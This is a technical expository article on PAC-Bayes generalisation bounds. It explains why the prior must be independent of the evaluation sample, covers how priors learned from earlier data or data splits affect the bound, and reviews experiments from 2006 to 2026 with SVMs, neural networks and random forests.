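# Data-dependent priors in PAC-Bayes bounds and what they cost when earlier training shapes the prior

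## What a PAC-Bayes bound says, and which data the prior may depend on

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that limit how often a trained predictor will err on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's error on a finite sample and on a penalty that grows with the distance between two probability distributions over predictors, the prior and the posterior. The prior serves as a reference point and is fixed without using the sample, while training produces the posterior. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with a chosen high probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the sample. The subject grew out of Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's 1997 analysis of a Bayesian-style estimator, and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems in 1998 and 1999.

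Because the penalty measures the posterior's distance from the prior, a prior close to the final posterior gives a better guarantee. It is natural to use data to find such a prior, and training in stages produces candidates as a by-product, since each run starts from an earlier run's weights. The theorem allows some of these priors with no added penalty and excludes others. A single step in its proof determines which are allowed.

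### Risk, prior and posterior

Suppose that examples, each an input with its correct label, are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A predictor h maps inputs to labels, and a loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction. To count errors, we set the loss to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example, which we can't compute without knowing the distribution. The empirical risk r(h) is the average loss on a sample S of n examples.

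If someone fixes h before seeing S, R(h) and r(h) are usually close. Hoeffding's inequality gives R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A bound like this, for a fixed predictor and computed from data not used to train it, is called a test-set bound.

Training on S invalidates the argument because it picks h for its low r(h), and among many candidates some will have a low r(h) by luck. For a finite list of M candidates, replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) fixes this. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 26%, where the risk is at most 32.2%. Alquier then considers a small neural network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. The list now has about 2 to the power of a million entries,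 and with 10,000 training images the same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate far above 100%, which is called vacuous because it is no better than the trivial bound.

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the list with distributions. A posterior Q is any distribution over predictors, and it may depend on the sample in any way. It defines a randomised predictor, or Gibbs classifier, which draws a fresh h from Q for each input and returns h's prediction. Its risk R(Q) and empirical risk r(Q) are the averages of R(h) and r(h) over draws from Q. Letting the predictors vote with weights Q gives a deterministic rule instead. The vote is wrong on an input only if predictors with at least half of the total weight are wrong on it, so it errs at most twice as often as the randomised predictor.

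The prior P is a second distribution over the same predictors. Despite their Bayesian names, the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule, and the prior need not express a correct belief. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound is looser but still valid.

The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when Q = P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives weight to predictors that P rules out. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor from a countable set, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), so a predictor with prior weight 1/1,000 costs 6.9 nats. For neural networks the usual choice is a pair of Gaussian distributions over the weights. When both have the same spread s in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres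 divided by 2s². Moving the centre by a distance of 1 with s = 0.03 costs 556 nats. As s shrinks to zero the cost grows without limit, which is why the theory works with randomised networks: under a continuous prior, a single exact weight vector has infinite divergence.

### The theorem and its inversion

The bound compares empirical risk and risk through the same divergence, applied to two biased coins:

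kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Let P be a prior that does not depend on S. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, stated it with ln((n + 1)/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ). He credited the underlying theorem to McAllester, and the version with KL divergences between Bernoulli distributions to a 2001 report he wrote with Langford. The smaller term, ln(2√n/δ), comes from Maurer (2013), *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which others cite by its first date, 2004. At n = 10,000, it is 3.9 nats smaller than Seeger's term.

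The guarantee covers every posterior Q at once, so it also covers one chosen after seeing S. The evaluation data is the sample S, over which r(Q) is an average and whose size n divides the KL term.

With c denoting the right-hand side, the risk is at most the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ c, because for fixed q, kl(q‖p) is zero at p = q and increases as p moves from q towards 1. There is no general formula for this p, but Seeger pointed out that Newton's method finds it easily, and so does bisection. When the empirical risk is zero, the upper bound is 1 − e^(−c).

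Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a looser bound that is easier to read, R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(c/2). The following values are for 10,000 evaluation examples, an empirical risk of 5% and δ = 0.05.

| KL term in nats | Limit on risk by numerical inversion | Limit on risk by Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| 500 | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| 5,000 | 50.3% | 55.0% |

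With a KL term of 5,000 nats, the guarantee is useless on a balanced two-class problem, where random guessing has an error rate of 50%. The gap between the last two columns widens when the empirical risk is small. With no errors and a KL term of 500 nats, numerical inversion gives 5.0% and Pinsker's inequality gives 15.9%. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in general, but in proportion to 1/n near zero error.

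### The proof

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets the argument out in full. It starts from an inequality known as the change of measure, which holds for any function f of the predictor and any two distributions Q and P:

average over Q of f(h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average over P of e^f(h) ).

To prove this, we write f(h) as the sum of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) and ln(e^f(h) · P(h)/Q(h)), and average over Q. The first term averages to the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second term is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f(h) · P(h)/Q(h), and the factor P/Q turns that average over Q into an average of e^f(h) over P. The inequality holds for any P and for each sample separately, with no probability over samples involved.

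Now choose f(h) = n · kl(r(h)‖R(h)). The coin divergence is convex, so its value at the averaged risks is at most the average of its values, and hence

n · kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S), where Z(S) = average over h from P of exp( n · kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ).

The last term does not depend on the posterior Q, so only one random number, Z(S), remains to be controlled. The theorem can therefore cover uncountably many posteriors without adding up a separate failure probability for each.

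Next, we average Z(S) over all possible samples, which by definition means drawing a sample first and then averaging over predictors from P. We then swap the two averages, so that we draw h from P first and then average over samples. **This swap is the only step that needs the prior to be independent of the sample.** The order makes no difference if P is the same for every S, but if P changes with S, there is no distribution from which to draw h before S exists, and the swapped expression has no meaning.

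After the exchange, h is a fixed predictor facing a random sample, and the task is to show that the average of exp(n · kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over samples is at most 2√n. For error counting, the number k of mistakes on n examples has a binomial distribution. The chance of k mistakes contains the factor R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), and exp(n · kl(k/n‖R)) contains the inverse of that factor, so the unknown risk cancels. The average equals

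sum over k from 0 to n of (n choose k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k),

which depends on n alone. Each term is itself a binomial probability and so at most 1. That already makes the sum at most n + 1, the constant in Seeger's statement. Maurer estimated the terms with Stirling's formula for factorials and obtained 2√n for n ≥ 8, and Seldin checks the seven smaller values directly. A convexity argument extends the result to any loss between 0 and 1. Maurer also proved that for error counting the sum is at least √n, so nobody can remove the logarithmic term from the theorem by sharpening this step.

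Z(S) is non-negative and has mean at most 2√n, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z(S) is at most ln(2√n/δ), and dividing by n gives the theorem.

### A prior that has seen the evaluation data

Ignoring the independence condition produces badly false guarantees. For example, consider a two-class problem with equally frequent labels and inputs that almost never repeat. A classifier called the memoriser stores a sample of 1,000 examples, returns the stored label for any stored input, and makes the same fixed guess for every other input. It makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong on half of all fresh data.

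If the prior and posterior both put all their weight on this memoriser, the KL term is zero. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the bound is ln(2√1,000/0.05)/1,000, about 0.0071, and inversion gives a risk of at most 0.71%, but the true risk is 50%. The bound fails like this on every sample, so the 5% failure probability allowed by δ does not explain the error.

In this example, the change of measure and Markov's inequality still hold, but the estimate of Z(S) fails. The memoriser has empirical risk 0 and risk 1/2, so Z(S) = exp(1,000 · ln 2) = 2^1,000 for every sample, while the proof requires the average of Z(S) to be at most about 63. The estimate 2√n is correct for any predictor fixed in advance, but the memoriser changes with the sample.

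Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*. Their basic inequality holds for any prior, including one that depends on all the data, if the average of Z(S) over samples replaces 2√n. For the memoriser that average is 2^1,000, and the corrected bound on the risk is 50.1%, which is true but useless. In principle, then, a prior may depend on the evaluation data, but someone has to bound the average of Z(S) for that kind of prior. Such corrections exist for priors that depend only weakly on any single example.

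With a fixed prior, the bound accounts for memorisation without any correction. Suppose the inputs come from a very large finite set, and let the prior be uniform over all labellings of that set. Let the posterior be uniform over the labellings that agree with the 1,000 examples. This randomised predictor behaves practically the same as the memoriser, reproducing the sample perfectly and guessing elsewhere, but the KL term now measures what the predictor took from the sample. Each stored label halves the number of remaining labellings, so the KL term is 1,000 · ln 2, or 693 nats, and the bound on the risk is 50.4%.

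### A prior learned from earlier data

Suppose instead that the data come in two sets. A procedure A turns the earlier set S1 into a prior A(S1), and the evaluation set S2 contains n further examples drawn independently of S1. Is A(S1) a legitimate prior for a bound computed on S2?

It is, and the proof takes a few lines. Hold S1 fixed at whatever value it took. The prior A(S1) is then one particular distribution, with the same standing as one that somebody wrote down years ago. Because S2 is independent of S1, knowing S1 changes nothing about S2, which is still a sample of n independent examples from the unknown distribution. Every step of the proof, the exchange included, goes through with S2 in the place of S. Given this value of S1, the probability of failure is at most δ. The same holds for every other value that S1 might have taken, so the overall probability of failure, an average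 over those values, is also at most δ. Writing r2(Q) for the empirical risk on S2 alone, with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

kl( r2(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖A(S1)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The argument holds for any procedure A. It could be a single training run, a thousand runs followed by a search over architectures, or a group of engineers choosing a prior from plots of S1. The formula contains no term for the distance between A(S1) and whatever A started from, so learning the prior adds nothing to the KL term. If A grossly overfits S1, the overfitting shows up as errors on S2. For example, if the memoriser of S1 is both prior and posterior, it gets about half of 1,000 fresh examples wrong, and the bound on its risk is about 56%.

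Because the theorem covers all posteriors at once, the posterior Q may come from training on S1 and S2 together, starting from the centre of the prior. The evaluation, however, must use only S2, so r2(Q) is the average loss over S2 and n is the size of S2. If an analyst also averaged the loss over S1 and counted S1 in the sample size, the proof would fail for the same reason as it did for the memoriser.

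S1 does not have to come from the same distribution as S2, or consist of independent examples, because the proof averages over S1 only in its last line. S2 is more restricted, since the prior must not depend on it. Stopping the prior's training when its score on S2 is best violates this condition, even if no gradients were computed on S2. If S1 influences which examples enter S2, as when a model trained on S1 is used to select hard cases, then S2 given S1 is no longer an i.i.d. sample from the distribution of interest. When S1 and S2 come from splitting a single dataset, the split must not depend on the content of the examples, and a random split meets this requirement. The main drawback of splitting is that it leaves fewer evaluation examples, so the KL term is divided by a smaller number.

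In the extreme case, the posterior equals the learned prior, so the KL term vanishes and the bound is close to a test-set bound. It is slightly looser than the best available test-set bound because, as Seldin notes, a direct argument for a predictor fixed in advance replaces ln(2√n/δ) with ln(1/δ). With no errors on 1,000 examples, the direct argument gives an upper limit of 0.30% on the error rate, compared with 0.71% from the PAC-Bayes formula.

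Independence can also hold for each predictor separately, without a single split shared by all of them. Seldin gives a theorem for m predictors, each trained on its own r examples out of n and validated on the other n − r. The choice of examples must not depend on their values, but the training sets may overlap, so one example can help train some predictors and validate others. The prior is a distribution over the indices 1 to m and is fixed before the data arrive, although the predictors themselves depend on the data. For each index, the validation examples are independent of the training examples, so the exponential average is at most 2√(n − r). The expectations over the prior and the data can be exchanged because the prior over indices is fixed. Under a uniform prior, the KL term is at most ln m, and the divisor in the bound falls from n to n − r.

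### Priors that depend on the distribution, and priors from a list

The exchange of averages requires a prior that does not vary with the sample, but the prior may depend on the distribution the sample is drawn from. For example, P can be a Gaussian centred on the average weights that a training algorithm would produce over all samples of size n from the true distribution. Nobody can compute this centre, but it is the same for every sample, so the proof still holds. Rivasplata and colleagues therefore class such priors as data-free.

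Because the prior's centre is unknown, the KL term is too, and theorists have to bound it instead. One way is to show that the algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing a single training example barely changes the weights. The weights from the actual sample are then close to their average with high probability, so the KL term is small. The oracle prior, which minimises the expected KL term, also depends on the unknown data distribution. Learned priors are attempts to approximate it.

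A last freedom concerns choosing among several priors with the evaluation data in hand. Suppose that K priors stand on a list that somebody drew up beforehand. Apply the theorem to each of them with failure probability δ/K. The probability that any of the K statements fails is at most δ, by the union bound, and replacing δ by δ/K adds exactly ln K to the numerator:

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Pj) + ln K + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n, for every Q and every j from 1 to K.

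The analyst can now look at the data and report whichever prior gives the smallest limit. The penalty for this choice is small, at 4.6 nats for a list of 100 priors and 13.8 nats for a list of a million. In the row of the table with a KL term of 500 nats, choosing from a million priors would raise the limit on the risk from 15.0% to 15.2%. Alquier gives a more flexible form, in which each entry j has a weight p(j), the weights add up to 1, and the penalty for using entry j is ln(1/p(j)). With unequal weights the list can be infinite, and larger weights give smaller penalties to the priors most likely to be chosen.

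Analysts usually apply this to settings they don't know how to fix in advance, such as the spread s of a Gaussian prior. They list a grid of values beforehand, tune s on the evaluation data, round the result to the grid, and add the logarithm of the grid's size to the bound's complexity term. The same method works for the free parameter λ that some PAC-Bayes bounds contain, which has to be fixed before the data arrive. Alquier compares two grids for λ. With n = 10,000, a grid of every whole number up to n adds 9.2 nats. A grid of only the powers of e in that range has ten values and adds 2.3 nats, but it gives a coarser choice of λ.

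The listed priors can themselves be learned. By the conditioning argument, K priors from K training runs on S1 count as listed in advance with respect to S2, and using S2 to choose among them adds ln K nats to the bound's complexity term. This addition stays small only while K is small compared with e^n. A list with a memoriser for every possible labelling of 1,000 inputs has at least 2^1,000 entries, so choosing the one that fits the sample adds at least 693 nats, and the bound on its risk is back above 50%.

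## Training the prior on part of the data, from 2006 onwards

Training the prior on part of a dataset leaves fewer examples for evaluating the bound. Suppose m of n examples, picked at random, train the prior P1, and r2(Q) is the average loss on the other n − m. The bound divides the KL term by n when a prior P0 is fixed in advance, but by n − m when the prior is P1. With P1, it also divides the confidence term, ln(2√(n − m)/δ), by n − m, and that term hardly shrinks when the sample does.

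### The break-even point

For the same posterior and the same empirical risk, the learned prior gives the better guarantee when

KL(Q‖P1) < (1 − m/n) · ( KL(Q‖P0) + ln(2√n/δ) ) − ln(2√(n − m)/δ).

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training examples. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 9.2 nats for the full sample and 8.8 nats for half of it. If the prior is trained on half of the data, the new KL term must therefore be at least 4.2 nats below half of the old one. If the prior is trained on 90% of the data, the new KL term must be at least 7.1 nats below a tenth of the old one.

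The following limits are for a posterior with an empirical risk of 2%.

| Prior | Evaluation examples | KL term in nats | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 60,000 | 5,000 | 13.4% |
| Trained on half of the data | 30,000 | 3,000 | 15.1% |
| Trained on half of the data | 30,000 | 2,496 | 13.4% |
| Trained on half of the data | 30,000 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Trained on 90% of the data | 6,000 | 100 | 5.9% |

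In the second row, the learned prior reduces the KL term by 40%, but the guarantee still gets worse. Whether splitting the data helps therefore depends on how much closer it brings the prior to the posterior. In early experiments, splitting helped in some cases but not in others.

### Experiments with support vector machines

In 2006, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor tried the idea on support vector machines (SVMs) in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*. An SVM maps each input to a vector of features and separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave a wide margin between it and the training examples. Its predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, given by a unit vector w.

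Their randomised classifier draws its weights from a Gaussian posterior with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, centred at a distance μ from the origin along w. When μ is large, nearly every draw predicts as the SVM does, whereas when μ is small the noise often changes the prediction. If the prior is the same Gaussian centred at the origin, the KL term is μ²/2, which is 50 nats at μ = 10. The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the analyst can search for the best μ without adding a correction for the search.

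The learned prior is centred at a distance η along the direction v of a separate SVM, trained on a random part of the training set. The posterior is centred at μw, where w is the direction of an SVM that still trains on the whole training set. The KL term is then half the squared distance between μw and ηv. The length η must be chosen from a list of J values fixed in advance, which adds ln J to the complexity term.

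The experiments used four two-class problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, with 50 random partitions of each problem into 80% training data and 20% test data. SVMs were trained with 225 combinations of two hyperparameters, and the combination with the lowest bound was kept. Between 10% and 50% of the training data was used for the prior, and the list held 1, 10, 100 or 500 lengths between 1 and 100. The table gives averages over the partitions, with half of the training data used for the prior in the two split columns.

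| Problem | Examples | Bound, prior at the origin | Bound, split, one length | Bound, split, ten lengths | Test error, split, ten lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 33.4% | 39.8% | 30.6% | 7.2% |
| Image segmentation | 2,310 | 25.4% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Waveform | 5,000 | 19.8% | 22.2% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Ringnorm | 7,400 | 21.2% | 26.5% | 10.9% | 2.6% |

With a single prior length, splitting the data made the bound worse on all four problems, except on Waveform with a tenth of the data given to the prior, where the bound was 19.7% instead of 19.8%. The loss grew with the prior's share of the data. On the breast cancer data, the bound rose from 34.1% with a tenth of the data to 39.8% with half. If the single length was 1, the lower end of the range, the prior was too close to the origin to help enough. Even in exactly the right direction, it would reduce the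 KL divergence for a posterior at μ = 10 only from 50 to 40.5 nats. This 19% reduction can't make up for losing half the evaluation data.

Using ten lengths reversed the result, and the bound on Ringnorm fell by almost half. Lists of 100 or 500 lengths gave little or no further improvement. Even with ten lengths, a small split did not always help. On the breast cancer data, a prior trained on 10% of the examples gave a bound of 33.7%, slightly worse than with no split. Ambroladze and colleagues concluded that the prior's direction matters more than its length. That is true once the list contains a suitable length, but the single-length results show how much an unsuitable one can loosen the bound.

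The smallest of these gains is doubtful for another reason. The published formula includes ln J for the list of lengths but no term for picking the best of 225 hyperparameter settings, each of which produces a different learned prior. Under the rule for choosing from a list, that choice adds at most ln 225, or 5.4 nats. On Ringnorm, which has 2,960 evaluation examples left, this adds a negligible 0.002 to the right-hand side. On the breast cancer data, which has only about 228 left, it adds 0.024, which could cancel the improvement from 33.4% to 30.6%.

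The bounds also remained far above the test errors. They apply to the randomised classifier, and the bound for the SVM itself is twice as large. Choosing hyperparameters with the bound took less computation than ten-fold cross-validation, because it needs two training runs per setting instead of about ten. The resulting classifiers were as accurate as those selected by cross-validation on the breast cancer data and nearly as accurate on Waveform. On image segmentation, the classifier selected using the bound had a test error of 5.6%, compared with 2.4% for cross-validation.

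### Better-shaped priors

*PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) replaced the list of priors with one mixture, P = π1P1 + … + πJPJ, whose weights add up to 1. The density of the mixture is at least πj times that of any component Pj, so KL(Q‖P) is at most KL(Q‖Pj) + ln(1/πj) for every j. With equal weights, ln(1/πj) is the same ln J as before. KL(Q‖P) can be smaller than this estimate, so computing it more exactly may give a tighter bound.

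They also considered a Gaussian prior stretched along the learned direction v. If its spread is τ along v and 1 in all other directions, the KL term is

½ · ( ln τ² + 1/τ² − 1 + a²/τ² + b² ),

where a is the distance between the two centres measured along v, and b is their distance at right angles to v. Suppose that the prior has the right direction but misses the right length by 10. An unstretched prior then costs 50 nats, and a prior with τ = 10 costs 2.3 nats, the same as choosing from a list of ten lengths. A wide spread is cheap here because it affects only one direction of the feature space.

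A third change was to the posterior. The "prior SVM" of Parrado-Hernández and colleagues is trained to keep its weight vector close to the learned prior, rather than close to the origin as in an ordinary SVM. This reduces the KL term directly. In their experiments, this algorithm gave the tightest bounds when combined with the split prior, and its accuracy was comparable to that of an SVM tuned by ten-fold cross-validation.

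The same paper contains a prior that requires no split. Its centre is η times the expected product of the label (+1 or −1) and the feature vector. Because this centre depends only on the data distribution, the prior is valid and the bound can be evaluated on all n examples. The expectation is unknown, but the sample average estimates it. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the estimate is within 4.72/√n of the truth with probability at least 97.5%. The KL term is then at most ½(d + 4.72η/√n)², where d is the distance from the posterior's centre to the estimated centre of the prior. With n = 5,920, η = 10 and d = 5, allowing for the estimation error raises the KL term in the bound from 12.5 to 15.8 nats.

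### The best possible prior, with and without data

The expected label-weighted feature vector is a convenient centre, but nothing makes it the best one. In 2003 Langford and Blum asked which prior minimises the expected value of the bound for a given learning rule. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, extended the question to priors that may look at part of the sample. They worked with a bound that is linear in the KL term. For a number β between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, every posterior Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

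R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

Let Q(S) be the posterior that the learning rule produces from the sample S, and let E stand for the average over samples. The prior affects only the KL term, so the best prior is the one with the smallest E KL(Q(S)‖P). Define P\* = E[Q(S)], the mixture of all the posteriors that the rule might produce, weighted by how likely each sample is. For any prior P,

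E KL(Q(S)‖P) = E KL(Q(S)‖P\*) + KL(P\*‖P).

To see this, we can write ln(Q/P) as the sum of ln(Q/P\*) and ln(P\*/P). The second term does not involve the sample, and drawing a sample S and then a predictor from Q(S) is the same as drawing a predictor from P\*, so the second term averages to KL(P\*‖P). This is zero when P = P\* and positive for any other prior, so P\* is the oracle prior. With this prior, the average KL term is the mutual information I(w; S) between the weights w and the sample, which measures in nats how strongly the sample determines the weights.

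Suppose the prior depends on a subset S_J of m examples. With S_J held fixed, the same argument gives the conditional oracle prior E[Q(S) | S_J], the mixture of the posteriors that are still possible given S_J. The expected KL term becomes the conditional mutual information I(w; S | S_J), which is never larger than I(w; S), but the divisor is now n − m.

To compare the two priors, we multiply both expected bounds by 2β(1 − β). The data-free oracle prior gives

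2(1 − β) · E r(Q) + ( I(w; S) + ln(1/δ) ) / n,

and the conditional one gives

2(1 − β) · E r2(Q) + ( I(w; S | S_J) + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − m).

Subtracting, and using 1/(n − m) − 1/n = m/(n(n − m)), we find that conditioning tightens the expected bound exactly when

I(w; S)/n − I(w; S | S_J)/(n − m) > 2(1 − β) · ( E r2(Q) − E r(Q) ) + ln(1/δ) · m/( n(n − m) ).

Dziugaite and colleagues print the last factor as m/(n − m)² in their main text, but in the appendix they derive the factor given here. The first term on the right is zero if the subset is chosen at random. The second term is small. With δ = 0.05, it is 0.00005 when the subset is half of 60,000 examples and 0.009 when it is 24 out of 100.

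The left-hand side therefore decides the matter. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(w; S) = I(w; S_J) + I(w; S | S_J), and with this substitution the left-hand side is positive exactly when

I(w; S_J) > (m/n) · I(w; S).

The examples used to train the prior must account for more than their proportional share of the information that the weights carry about the sample. For example, if a quarter of the data is used to train the prior, that quarter must account for more than a quarter of the information.

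A symmetric learning rule, meaning one that treats all its examples alike, can't meet this condition. Suppose the weights are a noisy average of the examples. If we know all the examples but one, we can subtract their effect and see much of what the last one contributed, which would otherwise be hidden by the variation in the others. More generally, when the examples are independent, the information that one more example adds about the weights never decreases as we learn more of the others. So if we reveal the examples of a symmetric rule one by one, each adds at least as much information as the one before, and the first m of the n examples add at most a fraction m/n of the total.

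An SVM's training objective treats all its examples alike. The gains in the 2006 experiments are still real, because the learned prior was compared with a prior at the origin, which may be very far from the oracle prior. These experiments show that using half the data to train the prior can improve on a poor choice of prior. Dziugaite and colleagues asked whether data can improve on the oracle prior itself.

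### An example with 100 points

Their example is a linear classifier that learns from 100 examples in one pass. Each input consists of a signal, which is a fixed vector multiplied by the label, and 1,000 further coordinates of pure noise. At step t, the algorithm adds the t-th input, multiplied by its label and by a step size of 1/t, to the weights. At the end, it adds Gaussian noise to the 1,000 weights for the noise coordinates.

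Over the training steps, the weights accumulate signal, which makes the classifier accurate, but they also accumulate noise from the inputs. A prior chosen before seeing the data cannot account for this noise, even if it is chosen with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. Dziugaite and colleagues calculated that the expected linear bound with the oracle prior is at least about 1.1, which is vacuous. With a prior conditioned on the first 24 examples, the expected bound is at most about 0.15.

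Conditioning helps here because the step size falls. The t-th example contributes to the variance of the weights in proportion to 1/t², so the first 24 examples account for 98% of the variance that comes from the data and about 98% of the information. They make up only 24% of the sample, so this case is far beyond the break-even point. With a constant step size, the rule would be symmetric and conditioning could not have helped.

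The constants in the appendix do not quite reproduce these figures. With the stated variance of 4 for the added noise, the paper's formula only shows that the data-free bound is at least 0.32, which is too low to prove it vacuous. With a variance of 1, the data-free bound is at least 1.06 and the bound after conditioning on 24 examples is at most 0.10, so the conclusion holds in that case.

### Experiments with neural networks

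Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data. SGD resembles the example in that the first batches can have a lasting influence on the final weights. Nobody can compute the conditional oracle prior for a network, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated it with a second training run.

The base run trains on the whole dataset and ends at weights w_S. The prefix run trains on only the first fraction α of the data, in the order the base run processes it. The two runs are coupled, sharing the same initial weights and the same batches until the prefix is first used up. The base run then moves on to new examples, while the prefix run goes back over the prefix. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the prefix run's weights at the step, chosen from a list, where they are closest to w_S. The posterior is a Gaussian of the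 same spread centred on w_S. With a fixed spread, the bound depends on the squared distance between the two centres divided by the size of the evaluation set, (1 − α)n, so a longer prefix helps only if the squared distance shrinks faster than that set.

The runs used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, with networks of between 400,000 and 840,000 weights. Coupling made the final weights much more predictable, and the correlation between the weights of the two runs grew with α. The fraction that minimised the scaled distance was above 0.2 for a fully connected network on MNIST, and between 0 and 0.1 for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on both datasets. Smaller batches, which make SGD more random, required a longer prefix.

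They also built priors from a "ghost sample", a fresh set of examples that replaces the data withheld from the prefix run. This comes closer to the conditional oracle prior, but ordinary users have no such data to spare. From α = 0.4 onwards, the prefix run alone came as close to the final weights as the run with the ghost sample. At α = 0, a prior from the ghost sample stands in for the data-free oracle prior, so finding the best fractions above 0 is some evidence that conditioning also helps real networks. This evidence is limited because a single ghost run gives only a noisy estimate of an average over all samples.

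In all three combinations of network and dataset, the best bound came from a prefix longer than zero. On MNIST, the best bound on the error rate was about 11%, compared with the previous best published bound of 46%, from Zhou and colleagues in 2019. The bound also depended strongly on when the base run stopped. Training to a lower error reduced the first term of the bound but increased the KL term by more, because the additional steps moved the weights in ways that the prefix run did not predict.

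In another set of experiments, they trained the posterior by minimising the bound, starting from the shared first part of the two runs. Both the test error and the bound fell steeply as α grew, up to about 0.9. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-20 network reached an error of about 0.20 with a bound of about 0.23, compared with an error of about 0.16 under ordinary training. If 90% of the data went to the prior, 5,000 examples remained for evaluation, and the narrow gap between error and bound leaves room for a KL term of roughly 15 nats at most. Almost all the learning would then have taken place in the prior. The figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 date from 2020 and are no longer current.

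### Cross-fitting: each half trains the other's prior

A single split uses the first part of the data only for the prior. Cross-fitting uses both halves for the prior and for evaluation, by training a prior on each half for a bound on the other and then combining the two bounds. Mhammedi and colleagues used the idea in 2019, and Zantedeschi and colleagues applied it to majority votes in 2021.

*A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) uses this approach for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on each prediction. The forest has 200 trees, half of them grown on each half of the data. The weights of the trees grown on one half are then learned and evaluated on the other. Without learned trees, the analyst would need to fix in advance a set of voters large enough to cover every possible task, and the size of that set would increase the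 KL term.

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, prove a guarantee of this kind for votes with fixed weights. Half S2 supplies the trees and the prior for the first vote, and half S1 is used to learn a posterior over the possible weightings of these trees. One weighting drawn from that posterior defines the vote. The second vote comes about in the same way with the halves exchanged. Write R1 and R2 for the risks of the two votes, and r1 and r2 for their empirical risks, each on the half that did not grow the vote's trees. With two halves of n/2 examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

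kl( (r1 + r2)/2 ‖ (R1 + R2)/2 ) ≤ ( D1 + D2 + 2 ln(4√(n/2)/δ) ) / n.

D1 and D2 are each the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the drawn weighting. They are not KL divergences, because the bound is for that one weighting and not for an average over the posterior.

The proof applies the conditioning argument to each half with failure probability δ/2, so both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. It then averages the two bounds and uses the convexity of the coin divergence to get the combined formula.

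Cross-fitting has n in the denominator where a single split has n/2, but its numerator contains two complexity terms. If both equal D, they contribute 2D/n, the same as the D/(n/2) from a single split. The union bound also adds ln 2 to the confidence term of each half, so the right-hand side is slightly larger for cross-fitting. With n = 60,000 and D = 1,000, it is 0.03365, compared with 0.03363 for a single split. The advantage of cross-fitting is that it uses every example both to train a prior and to evaluate a predictor.

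The guarantee bounds the average of the two votes' risks, R1 and R2, which is the risk of a predictor that picks one of the two votes by a fair coin toss for each input. It limits each vote's own risk only indirectly, because neither R1 nor R2 can be more than twice the average. A single vote that pools both sets of trees can err only where at least one of the two votes errs, ties aside, so its risk is also at most twice the average.

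An analyst who wants a bound on one of the votes can get a better one by stopping the proof before the last step, where the two separate bounds already hold simultaneously at the same confidence. By the same convexity, the average of the two separate limits is never larger than the combined limit. The combined form is mainly useful as a single objective to minimise in training.

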